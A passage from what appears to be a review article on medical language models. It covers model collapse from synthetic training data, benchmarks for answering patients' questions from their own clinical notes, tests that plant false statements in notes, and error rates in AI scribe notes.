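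Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer model, failed differently. Trained on 1,000 records of glaucoma patients, it used a wider variety of words with each generation, which would have looked like an improvement to a developer who checked only that measure. But many of the new words had nothing to do with eye disease, and terms for the types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent.

Including the patient's information in the input did not prevent the decline. He and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to write discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medication lists. Over the generations, the share of the patient's discharge medicines mentioned in the instructions fell by 69.1%. Specific guidance, such as how to take a medicine or when to seek help, fell from 7.89 to 1.18 instances per 1,000 words. Each model learned from instructions that used less of the patient's information than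 those used to train the previous model. Supplying the note during training is therefore not enough if the training answers ignore it.

In a study by He and colleagues, a model that writes chest X-ray reports always received real images, but from the second round of training onwards it learned from artificial reports. Its rate of false reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" despite a dangerous abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Its detection of five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, while its hallucination rate stayed at about 20%. The researchers conclude that the model became dangerous by omitting real disease, not by inventing it.

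Some of the paper's figures conflict with that conclusion. In one analysis, detection of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, falls from 82% to 30%, but in another, the share of images for which the model reported it rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. The share of reports that called the X-ray normal also ends at 95.2%. The software in the second analysis may have counted "no pneumothorax" as a report of pneumothorax. Otherwise, the model reported many collapsed lungs that did not exist. The evidence for omission is fairly strong, but the claim that fabrication did not increase is less certain.

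Two physicians also edited 100 discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable, without knowing which model generation had produced each one. They changed 56.8% of the text from a model trained on real summaries and 65.4% after one round of training on artificial ones. After two or more rounds, they changed 87.6% on average and kept less than 22% of the original text. He and colleagues therefore concluded that the documents become clinically useless after two generations. The effect of a single round is much less certain, because 65.4% lies within the margin of error for the 56.8% figure (46.9% to 66.7%).

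### What changes when human records stay in the mix

One objection is that developers rarely discard all their human data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Position* when discussing model collapse, the decline of models trained on the output of earlier models. They argue that many of the best-known experiments delete the real data after each round, and that the worst outcomes are avoidable when real and synthetic data accumulate together.

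He et al.'s own tests largely support the objection. They retrained GPT-2 on 5,000 radiology reports per generation, with different shares of real reports. The table gives its perplexity on real reports after four generations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Training text | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Real reports only, at the start | about 5.4 |
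| All synthetic | 211.5 |
| All synthetic, rising to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Making a quarter of the reports real prevented almost all of the rise. Adding more synthetic text did not help, although the results varied too much to show that it made things worse. The filter kept the synthetic reports most like real ones and the most unusual real reports. Filtering barely changed perplexity but raised the number of different words in the model's output from 43 to 93.

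The model trained only on synthetic data used a vocabulary of 62 words, while the original model used thousands. Including 25% real data preserved the model's ability to predict real reports but not the variety of its own writing. He and colleagues recommend that real records make up at least 50% to 75% of the training data, but this threshold is based on small models and may not suit larger ones.

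Theoretical studies find that fresh human data helps but differ on how much is needed. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a minimum weight for newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for well-behaved models, but that some models still collapse severely. The survey *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

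These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight different definitions of collapse in 28 publications. Some require errors to grow without limit, while others require only that rare cases disappear or that models produce things the real data never contained. In one experiment they re-examined, a small language model trained on its own output levelled off at a perplexity 12.5% to 50% above its starting point, but it still produced text that the original model would never have written. That model had not collapsed under the definition that requires unlimited error growth, but its inventions could harm a patient who received them as medical advice.

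Schaeffer and colleagues are also defending the pre-training of large general models, where human text is plentiful. Fine-tuning sets for doctor models can be entirely synthetic, as the 10,000 NoteChat dialogues were. But fine-tuning is usually a single round of training on top of a base model that learned mostly from human text, so it is much milder than four closed generations. AMIE's repeated rounds of training came closer to a loop, though its developers also used real transcripts.

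A loop could also form through hospital records. According to He and colleagues, 31.5% of US hospitals were using generative AI in clinical work in 2024. If a language model drafts a note and a teacher model later turns it into a dialogue, the doctor model trained on that dialogue is two steps removed from a human account of the patient, even though its developers believe they started from a real record.

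## Tests of answering from the patient's own notes

A medical chatbot needs a new patient's notes when it answers, because even better training data won't include what is in that patient's record. Several teams have tested answering from notes on questions about hospital stays. They have mostly measured whether the model finds the right sentences in the note, and have seldom counted the unsupported statements that remain in its answers.

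### How a system answers from a note

Suppose a note has four sentences. The patient has type 2 diabetes (1), takes metformin (2), is allergic to penicillin (3) and should stop metformin before a scan next week (4). She asks what she takes for her diabetes and at what dose. A fully grounded system would work like this:

1. It numbers the sentences of the note, so that later steps can point to them.
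2. It selects the sentences that matter for the question, here 2 and 4.
3. It writes a short answer from those sentences alone.
4. It links each statement in the answer to its evidence, so "You take metformin" points to sentence 2 and the warning about the scan points to sentence 4.
5. It checks the links, and removes or rewrites any statement that the linked sentence doesn't support.
6. It declines to answer where the note has no information. No sentence gives the dose, so the system tells the patient that the note doesn't record it.

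Some systems write the answer before they choose the evidence. In *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) have the model apply three tests to each link between a statement and a note sentence in the fifth step. The statement must refer directly to information in the note sentence, it must lose specific evidence if that sentence is removed, and the connection must not depend on inference. "You take 500 mg twice a day" would fail if linked to sentence 2, which names the drug but gives no dose. VeriFact similarly checks finished texts against the patient's whole record.

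### The ArchEHR-QA test

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) presents ArchEHR-QA, a test of answering questions from the patient's own electronic health record (EHR). It has 134 cases, each pairing a question from a patient or relative with part of a hospital note.

Messages that patients send about their own records are private, so the researchers combined two public sources. The questions came from HealthCareMagic, the consultation site that also supplied ChatDoctor's training conversations. The notes were discharge summaries from MIMIC, a database of de-identified hospital records. For each question, a search program retrieved ten summaries. The researchers chose one that could be used to answer the question, then edited details in the question to match the summary, such as changing "mother" to "father".

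The person asking is therefore unrelated to the patient in the note. The pairing also makes the test easier than real use, because the researchers looked for notes that could answer the question, while real patients often ask about things that aren't in their notes.

Annotators then labelled every sentence in the note as essential to the answer, supplementary (helpful but not required) or not relevant. Clinicians wrote a reference answer of about 75 words. An average excerpt has 26 sentences, of which 6.6 are essential and 5.2 supplementary. The researchers had already removed paragraphs with nothing relevant, so a system never has to search a complete record.

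The distinction between essential and supplementary is partly a matter of judgment. When clinicians reviewed the first set of labels, they kept 77.1% of them, and a second reviewer kept 84.7% of the clinicians' versions. In both reviews, the most common change was from essential to supplementary.

The main score, which the researchers call factuality, is an F1 score for citations, calculated from the pooled counts of all cases. Precision is the share of cited sentences that are essential, and recall is the share of essential sentences that the system cites. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested three open models on 100 cases, with three ways of producing citations. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

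| Model | Answer and citations together | Answer first, then citations | Filtered evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.7 | 47.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 4 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 42.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42.4 | 47.7 | 42.2 |

Llama 4 had the best result, 51.8%, which means that its choice of evidence matched the annotators' only moderately well. The score doesn't measure how many of its statements were false. The model's precision was 56.9% and its recall 47.6%, so it failed to cite more than half of the essential sentences. Many of its other citations were reasonable, since precision rises to 79.1% if supplementary sentences also count as correct.

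This score has little to do with fabrication. A simple comparison system copied, word for word, the note sentences most similar to the question until it reached the length limit. It couldn't invent anything, yet it scored 46.2%, below Llama 4's best result. A system can also invent a statement without losing points, because scoring may ignore answer sentences that have no citation, according to the 2025 competition rules on the ArchEHR-QA website.

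### Why answering first beat selecting evidence first

The evidence-first method did badly largely because of how it selected evidence. A separate program scored each sentence for similarity to the question and passed only the closest matches to the language model. But the sentence that answers a question may not resemble it. In one case, a relative asked why doctors had given an 88-year-old woman antibiotics, and part of the answer was a chest X-ray that suggested pneumonia. A similarity filter can easily discard a sentence reporting such a result, and the model then can't recover it.

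The scores fit this explanation. With filtered evidence, Llama 4's recall was 32.8%, compared with 47.6% when it answered first, while its precision was slightly higher, at 59.2%. Nearly all of the drop in performance came from essential sentences that the model never cited.

Writing an answer first may also make the evidence easier to recognise. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that judging which sentences a written answer relies on is easier than judging relevance in the abstract. Their system drafts several answers with citations, then labels a note sentence essential only if the drafts would lose their support without it. It writes the final answer from the essential sentences.

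Later results suggest that the order of selecting evidence and writing the answer matters less than the quality of the selection. In the 2026 competition, Arvan and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 62.9% for selecting evidence. Majeedi and colleagues' system, which has a language model select the evidence before writing anything, reached 63.7%.

Answering first also has a risk that these scores can't detect. A model may write a plausible sentence from general medical knowledge and then cite the closest match in the note, which might support the sentence but was not its source. Checking the citations is therefore especially important in systems that answer first.

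### A correct citation for a wrong claim

One ArchEHR-QA case shows how an answer can cite the right evidence and still be wrong. A relative asks why surgeons operated on a 59-year-old man with an aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. Sentence 1 of the note records that he came to the hospital for emergency repair of a ruptured aneurysm, and sentence 2 describes the repair. Sentence 3 refers to the operative note for details, including two cardiac arrests. The first two sentences are essential and the third is supplementary.

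Llama 4, writing its answer and citations together, cited all three:

precision = 2/3

recall = 2/2 = 1

F1 = 2 × (2/3) × 1 / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8

That is a high score for this test, but the answer ends with the false claim that surgeons performed the procedure to save the man's life after his heart stopped twice during the operation. The citation to sentence 3 is correct, since that sentence records the arrests, but arrests during surgery can't be the reason for starting it.

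The false claim did not lower the score, which fell below 1 only because sentence 3 is supplementary. Under a more lenient version that accepts supplementary sentences, the same answer scores a perfect 1.

Llama 4's answer-first response to this question cited only sentences 1 and 2, so it earned a perfect score of 1 even on the strict version. But it said that surgeons had used a graft and a cooling technique "due to the complexity of the case", a reason not given in the excerpt. Llama 3.3, which wrote its answer and citations together, reported the rupture and the repair without adding any reasons. Its answer also scored 1, so the metric does not distinguish between the two.

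Some of the human-written material has similar faults. The clinician's reference answer for this case gives the two arrests as a reason the surgery was necessary, although annotators were instructed not to infer anything the note doesn't state. The sample answer on the ArchEHR-QA website states that the rupture caused the aneurysm, which is backwards. A second ArchEHR-QA score measures how closely a system's answer resembles the clinician's, so it can reward a system for repeating the clinician's mistake.

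Soni and Demner-Fushman also reviewed a few of Llama 4's answer-first responses by hand. The response with the best factuality score, which was about antibiotics, correctly named pneumonia as the reason but described a chest X-ray "that indicated low oxygen levels". An X-ray can't measure oxygen, and the doctors had ordered it because the patient's oxygen was already low.

In the case with the lowest factuality score, a woman asked whether her husband was taking his tuberculosis medicines in the right order. Llama 4 replied that the note specified no order. The reviewers marked this wrong because the note contained a schedule for gradually reducing another drug, dexamethasone. A system can evidently fail at the last step by saying information is missing when it isn't. The reviewers' judgment was a little harsh in this case, since the woman had asked whether to take rifampicin before or after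 meals, and a dexamethasone schedule doesn't answer that.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) reports on a competition built on 120 of the cases. Twenty-nine teams submitted 75 systems. Of the 24 teams that described their methods, 20 selected evidence before writing the answer.

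The winning team, LAMAR, had one language model write artificial examples of the task. A second model used those examples to guide its selection of sentences, and the system wrote its answer from the selected sentences. LAMAR's F1 was 58.8%, compared with 43.7% for the organisers' baseline, in which Llama 3.3 wrote the answer and citations together. LAMAR found 72.0% of the essential sentences and the baseline found 32.8%, but only about half of LAMAR's citations were to essential sentences.

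The ranking depended heavily on which text the answers were compared with. The organisers first compared the wording of answers with the essential note sentences and the question, and the team DMIS Lab came first. When they revised the sentence labels and compared the wording with clinicians' answers instead, the team fell to 19th. Its F1 for evidence dropped only from 58.6% to 52.8%, but its average score for wording dropped from 48.8% to 15.4%.

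DMIS Lab's answers probably stayed very close to the wording of the notes. In the first comparison, they scored 92.4% on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether one text is consistent with another, while the next best team scored 74.9%. Copying a hospital note helps avoid unsupported statements but doesn't explain the note well to a patient. The final ranking may therefore have penalised the caution that grounding is meant to encourage. Soni and colleagues relied on automatic scores and had no time for human evaluation, which they describe as the gold standard.

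The 2026 round added 47 cases, for a total of 167, and divided the procedure into four subtasks. The best scores below are from the leaderboards that Majeedi and colleagues published.

| Subtask | Test cases | Best score (%) | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's question briefly in clinical terms | 47 | 31.2 | Similarity to a clinician's version |
| Select the necessary note sentences | 47 | 63.7 | F1 against essential sentences |
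| Write an answer of up to 75 words | 47 | 36.3 | Similarity to a clinician's answer |
| Link answer sentences to their evidence | 147 | 81.5 | F1 against annotated links |

The 63.7% for selecting evidence isn't directly comparable with LAMAR's 58.8%, because the cases were new and the 2025 score used the citations in finished answers. The 81.5% for linking is less encouraging than it looks, because the systems were linking sentences from clinicians' answers rather than their own. Clinicians had written those answers from the notes, so evidence usually existed, and finding it is easier than noticing that a model's claim has none.

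Leading systems relied on repeated attempts and voting. Majeedi and colleagues used an automatic search to find good prompts for GPT-4.1, ran it five times on each note, and kept the sentences it selected at least three times. But strict voting doesn't always help. In *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Irankhah and Fodeh (2026) combined several models. On the 20 practice cases, requiring a majority gave an F1 of 53.4%, while accepting any sentence selected by at least one run gave 64.2%, because recall rose from 42.2% to 63.6%.

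Irankhah and Fodeh also tried something close to the full grounding procedure. A model writes a draft with citations, then rewrites it using only the cited sentences, with instructions to add no new facts. In practice tests, a single model working this way scored 33.6%, about the same as their best set-up (34.0%). But these scores measure similarity to a clinician's answer, so they don't show whether the restriction prevented unsupported statements. Some errors remained, mostly when an answer combined several pieces of evidence into a claim that none of them fully supported, as the aneurysm answer did.

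Neither round tested answers in the form a patient would read. The 2025 rules specified professional language and left simplification to a later step. Arvan and colleagues found that their system's answers were about three school grades harder to read than the clinicians'. A model that rewrote the system's answers for patients could introduce new errors after the evidence checks had finished.

### Med-HEAL and errors in reading discharge summaries

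In *Med-HEAL*, Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026) judged whether whole answers were correct, which is closer to measuring hallucination than citation F1 is. They gave BioMistral-7B, a model trained further on medical research papers, 962 questions about real discharge summaries, along with the summaries. GPT-4o compared the answers with reference answers and judged 348 (36.2%) wrong, even though the model had the summaries.

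BioMistral answered 74.1% of questions correctly when the patient had one discharge summary, 62.3% with two and 38.9% with three. Liao and colleagues conclude that it struggles to combine information from long records. But BioMistral can take in only about 4,000 tokens, and long notes use up most of that, so it may have answered some questions without part of the record.

GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers into overlapping types. It found factual errors in 98.0%, incomplete reasoning in 82.2% and "fabricated sources" in only 5.2%. Liao and colleagues take this to mean the model mostly failed to put the evidence together and seldom invented unsupported facts.

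The paper's own examples cast doubt on that reading. One question asked what had caused a patient's thigh fracture and how doctors had treated it. The reference answer gave a medication as the cause and a hip replacement as the treatment, but BioMistral described a fall and an operation to insert a nail. A human reviewer marked this as both fabrication and factual error. GPT-4o's explanation covered the correct name of the drug and the usual treatment for such fractures, but didn't mention the invented fall. The 5.2% figure therefore probably undercounts invented facts.

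#### Using past errors as examples

Liao and colleagues collected the wrong answers and used them to help models correct new ones:

1. The model answers the question from the note.
2. It reviews its answer and identifies the most serious error. If it finds none, the answer stands.
3. If it finds one, the system retrieves an example from a patient with a similar discharge summary, and the model tries again with the example and its own criticism in view.
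4. The model checks the new answer and goes back to the old one if the revision has made things worse.

They tested this on five models, all of which had the notes in every run.

| Model | Correct without the remedy | Correct with the remedy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | < 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | 0.02 |
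| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | 0.07 |

The gain was large for DeepSeek and small for the others. Retrieved examples of past mistakes, without self-criticism, gave little or no improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy. The comparison doesn't include self-criticism without examples, so it's unclear how much the examples contribute. The table also gives the best result for each model, which somewhat overstates the method's benefit.

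The percentages include a correction for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge, based on 100 answers that medical students had also checked. The data behind this correction are questionable because the paper describes a sample in which GPT-4o had judged 37 answers wrong, but the published comparison with the students shows only 15. BioMistral's starting score is also far below its 63.8% in the first experiment, and the correction explains only about three points of that gap.

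Self-criticism did little to improve the answers of BioMistral, the only medically fine-tuned model in the group. Liao and colleagues report that it couldn't follow the instruction to find its own mistakes and often produced unrelated biomedical text. It is also an older model with little room for long notes, so its medical training may not be the cause. Still, a developer can't assume that a medically fine-tuned model can check its own answers against a note, and may need a separate model for that step.

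### A chatbot trained on synthetic conversations and given the note

Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025) describe NoteAid-Chatbot in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*. They designed it to explain discharge notes to patients, combining synthetic training conversations with grounding in a note. They had GPT-4o-mini write 10,000 artificial discharge notes, then a conversation about each one between an educator and a patient. They instructed the model to give evidence from the note for everything the educator said, but they describe no check that the evidence was real.

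They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, on conversations from 8,000 of the notes. Unlike the NoteChat-based training that Oomen described, this training included the note in the model's input, so the model could learn to copy doses instead of guessing them.

In a second stage, the chatbot explained other notes to a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini. The patient then took a multiple-choice test on the note, and training rewarded the chatbot according to the result:

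reward = (questions the patient answered correctly) / (all questions)

The chatbot also has the note when it talks to patients. In the paper's experiment with human educators, every educator, human or chatbot, had access to the note during the session. One passage seems to contradict this by stating that the humans saw the note beforehand while the chatbot had no "prior exposure to the content". It probably means that only the humans had time to read the note in advance.

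The evaluation by Jang and colleagues covered wording, readability, coverage of medical topics, conversational skill and the patient's test results. They did not measure fabrication, and they acknowledge that they have no quantitative method for detecting or preventing hallucinations.

The test-based reward partly protects against false statements. If the chatbot misstates a dose and the test asks about it, the simulated patient will probably answer wrongly and the reward will fall. But each note had only about five to ten questions, so inventing a detail on any other subject doesn't lower the reward. The chatbot's answers also became shorter during this stage, which Jang and colleagues see as an advantage. But the reward wouldn't fall if the chatbot left out an important warning that no question covered.

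In a trial with students playing patients, four people taught by the chatbot averaged 71.9% on a comprehension test, compared with 65.0% for five taught by non-experts and 75.0% for four taught by an expert. These groups are far too small to rank the educators, and a comprehension test can't show whether the chatbot also told people things that were not in the note.

### Comparing the same model with and without the note

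The ArchEHR-QA experiments, Med-HEAL and the NoteAid-Chatbot study show how well models use notes, but not how many errors the notes prevented, because the models had at least part of the note in every test of answering. To isolate the effect of grounding, researchers would have to ask one model the same questions with and without the note and compare the number of unsupported statements.

Irankhah and Fodeh come closest to testing a system with and without the patient's notes, but their system's task was to restate patients' questions, not answer them. It scored 33.1% in practice runs, where it could read the notes, and 27.1% in the final test, which supplied none. The cases and the scoring also changed, so the missing notes may explain only part of the drop. Pandit and colleagues tested the same models with and without a source text, but those models judged ready-made answers about medical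 research instead of writing their own answers about a patient.

Comparing hallucination rates alone could also mislead, because a model that always declined to answer would never hallucinate but would be useless. Researchers would therefore need to count refusals and correct, supported answers as well as hallucinations.

A useful third version of each case would give the model the note with the essential sentences removed. ArchEHR-QA's labels make this easy to set up, although researchers would have to check that no remaining sentence reveals the answer. A model that relies on the note should then reply that the note doesn't contain the information. If it still gives a specific reason for the antibiotics, it is guessing from what usually happens to such patients. Running the test on both a doctor model trained on synthetic dialogues and its base model would also show whether that training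 had made the guessing worse.

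## Tests that plant false statements in the note or the question

A grounded chatbot's answers depend on its source, so one that follows a clinical note perfectly will also repeat the note's errors. Researchers test for this by planting a false statement in a note or question and counting how often the model repeats it. These tests cover only the last step, from the source text to the answer. Most of the models tested were general-purpose, not medical chatbots trained on synthetic dialogues.

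### Invented details in a patient's case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, and had physicians validate them. The invented details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a finding called "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The team collected 5,400 answers from six models and counted an answer as a hallucination if it repeated or elaborated on the invented detail. In one answer, a model described the non-existent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

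The models gave such answers in 50% to 82.7% of cases under ordinary conditions. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced this rate, but lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, did not. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the test on GPT-5.

| Prompt | Average of the six models | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 53% | 65% |
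| With warning | 44% | 23% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the warning and much better with it. GPT-5 could apparently detect most of the invented details, but usually didn't flag them unless the prompt encouraged it to. Newer models have replaced both, so these rates may not apply to current models.

Every case in the test contained a falsehood, so a model that doubted everything would have got a perfect score. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a similar test for laboratory data, but pairs each altered text with a verified original so that the test also detects false alarms. Without such pairs, nobody can tell how many true but unusual findings the warned models would also have rejected.

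The invented details are also unlike most errors in real notes. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classifies the test as not mimicking real-world use, because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. A model with enough medical knowledge could notice that serum neurostatin doesn't exist, but it couldn't use that knowledge to tell that a patient takes 850 mg of metformin when the note says 500 mg.

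### False advice in discharge notes

Omar's group used more realistic material in a second study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from Mount Sinai, which led the work, the researchers took real discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. They also collected health myths from Reddit and used 300 scenarios written by physicians. One altered note included advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

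The press release counts nine models and more than a million prompts, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center puts the published totals at 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026) reports that the models failed on 47% of the false discharge notes. The models were fooled less often by social media posts, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Larger models were generally less susceptible, with some exceptions.

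Mount Sinai quotes one of the study's leaders as saying that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The gap between notes and social media is weak evidence for this, because the claims differed as well as the style. Myths on Reddit are often well known, and the models' pre-training data probably included text debunking them, whereas the researchers had made up the false recommendations in the notes.

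A better test keeps the claim the same and changes only the wording. The team also did this, presenting each claim once in neutral terms and ten times with a common logical fallacy, and the wording affected the answers. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) goes further, using 10,932 medical questions to separate a false claim's content from its apparent source.

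### Unsupported diagnoses in a hospital record

The test in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) is the closest to a chatbot grounded in a patient's notes. It used the records of 300 hospital stays. For each stay, a language model reworded one passage of a note, then made a second version that also mentioned a diagnosis absent from the record, worded as a possibility, as a doctor might.

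Six other models then summarised the records. The team told them to write only from the notes, add no diagnoses and keep uncertain findings uncertain. The team counted a planted diagnosis as passed on if it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the summary of the reworded one. "Related" diagnoses often occur with the patient's main illness, and "unrelated" ones rarely do.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered records (1–5, LLM judge) | Related diagnoses passed on | Unrelated diagnoses passed on |
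|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.72 | 31.2% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 2.66 | 24.6% | 16.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.48 | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.35 | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.28 | 9.7% | 7.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 1.92 | 5.8% | 2.5% |

The two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most planted diagnoses. This may not hold for more accurate models in general, since both are versions of Gemma and Llama 4 Scout does not fit the pattern. But the pattern would make sense, because a model that reads the record more thoroughly will also repeat more of the errors in it.

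The models nearly always kept the planted diagnosis as a possibility rather than stating it as fact. This followed their instructions, and a checker that compared the summary with the altered record would have found no error. Overall quality scores also barely changed.

A clinician reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses and considered only 14 unsupported by the record, so the rates in the table include some reasonable suggestions. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

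### How often real notes are wrong

Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain at least one error and four omissions on average. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to sign.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Some consultations were recordings, many with actors as patients, and others were scenarios the team had written. One AI model searched the resulting 565 notes for errors, then two models tried to refute each suspected error, with a third settling disagreements. At least one error remained after this check in 31.3% of the notes, with rates from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided, lowers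 the overall rate to 24.8%.

These figures depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one on a sample of notes, the share of suspected errors that a reviewer accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. Both also thought that every rejected error they saw was genuine. The strict count may be too low, although clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever a reviewer flags.

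The study didn't include notes written by doctors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of the vendor's AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. Human-written notes may be somewhat safer sources, but they still contain many mistakes.

The largest group of scribe errors concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the doctor recommended up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded half that dose. In another, a patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, and the scribe's note listed a definite aspirin allergy although the patient's answer was inaudible on the recording.

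### Why faithfulness and correctness conflict

Suppose a chatbot has the note with the invented allergy, and the patient with chest pain later asks it whether to take aspirin, which doctors often give for a suspected heart attack. If the chatbot must follow the note, it will advise against aspirin, and the patient may miss a useful treatment. If it is allowed to overrule the note, it could recommend aspirin, which would be right for this patient but dangerous for one whose allergy is real. Both patients' notes contain the same words, so medical knowledge alone can't reveal which note is wrong.

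A chatbot that corrects false entries in a note can make more errors than one that always follows the note, because it may also overrule true entries. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recorded aspirin allergies are wrong. A chatbot that always follows the note is wrong about 50 patients. A second chatbot overrules 80% of the wrong entries, which leaves 10 errors, but it also overrules 10% of the 950 true ones, which adds 95. It is wrong about 105 patients, 95 of whom are allergic to aspirin.

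In general, let p be the share of entries that are wrong, c the share of wrong entries the chatbot corrects and f the share of true entries it overrules. Then:

error rate when following the note = p

error rate when correcting it = p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × f

Correcting the note reduces errors only if f is less than c × p / (1 − p). In this example the limit is about 4.2%, so overruling one true entry in 20 (5%) would add more errors than the corrections remove. The formula counts all errors as equally serious, although giving aspirin to someone with a severe allergy may be worse than withholding it.

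A chatbot has almost no way to tell whether a bare allergy entry is true, so c and f will be close together and the chatbot should not overrule the note. But the advice to drink cold milk is wrong for any patient with that kind of bleeding, so the chatbot can use a medical reference to catch it with little risk of overruling something true. The difficult cases lie in between, such as an unusually high dose that a specialist chose on purpose but that would look like a typing error when checked against medical knowledge.

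Too much correction also causes problems outside medical records. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that when models check a question's assumptions poorly, their answers get worse overall.

### Checking the record, raising doubts and asking the patient

When an entry in the note is doubtful, a chatbot can state what the note contains, explain the doubt and refer the decision to a clinician, instead of just repeating the entry or overruling it. It first has to notice that the entry may be wrong.

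One way to catch a false statement is to compare several documents. If last year's clinic letter records that the patient took aspirin without trouble, the new allergy entry should be checked. But having the whole record is not enough. The models in the study by Liu and colleagues had every note from the hospital stay, and the planted diagnosis appeared in only one, but they still repeated it. Nobody had asked them to look for inconsistencies, so a system designed to do that might do better.

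Agreement between notes can also mislead, because staff and software copy text from one note to the next. An error in five notes may have come from one mistake. Extra AI-written notes can lower accuracy even when nobody has planted an error in them. The main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on the five-point scale when summaries by a language model made up half of the record than when copied snippets of human notes took up the same space.

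An automatic checker has the same weakness if its evidence is wrong. *MedFabric* (2026) tested detectors on answers about medical research that had been made false by changing a few words. When given incorrect evidence, the detectors did worse than chance. The test did not use clinical notes, but a checker that retrieves a mistaken note could fail in the same way, rejecting a true statement because it conflicts with the note.

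Prompts can make models more likely to flag doubtful input, as the warning in Omar and colleagues' test did. A related study led by Mount Sinai gave 20 models 601 cases with potentially unsafe instructions. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that short reminders to verify or escalate such requests reduced harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. That study tested whether models followed bad instructions, not whether they accepted false facts, but both tasks require the model to flag a problem with its input.

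Training may also help. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models often comply with requests for false medical information even when they have the knowledge to spot the problem. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* reports that targeted fine-tuning improved the models' responses. Synthetic dialogues that follow their notes closely will rarely show a doctor questioning the record. Fine-tuning a doctor model on thousands of them could therefore teach it to accept whatever note it receives, though none of these studies tested that.

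The simplest solution for the aspirin allergy is to ask the patient again, since the scribe invented the entry only because the first answer was inaudible. The chatbot could ask what happened the last time the patient took aspirin, which would also help a clinician distinguish an allergy from an upset stomach.

Patients can also give a chatbot false information. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collects real patient questions containing false or unsafe assumptions that a physician had to correct. In one case from *MedDialBench* (2026), a simulated patient had a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic medicine but invented a headache and neck pain, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis instead. The researchers had instructed this patient to make up symptoms, so the case doesn't show how often real patients mislead a chatbot. But it suggests that a patient's answer should not simply replace the note,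 especially when the answer would remove a warning about a drug.

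## Trials of retrieval from medical literature and guidelines

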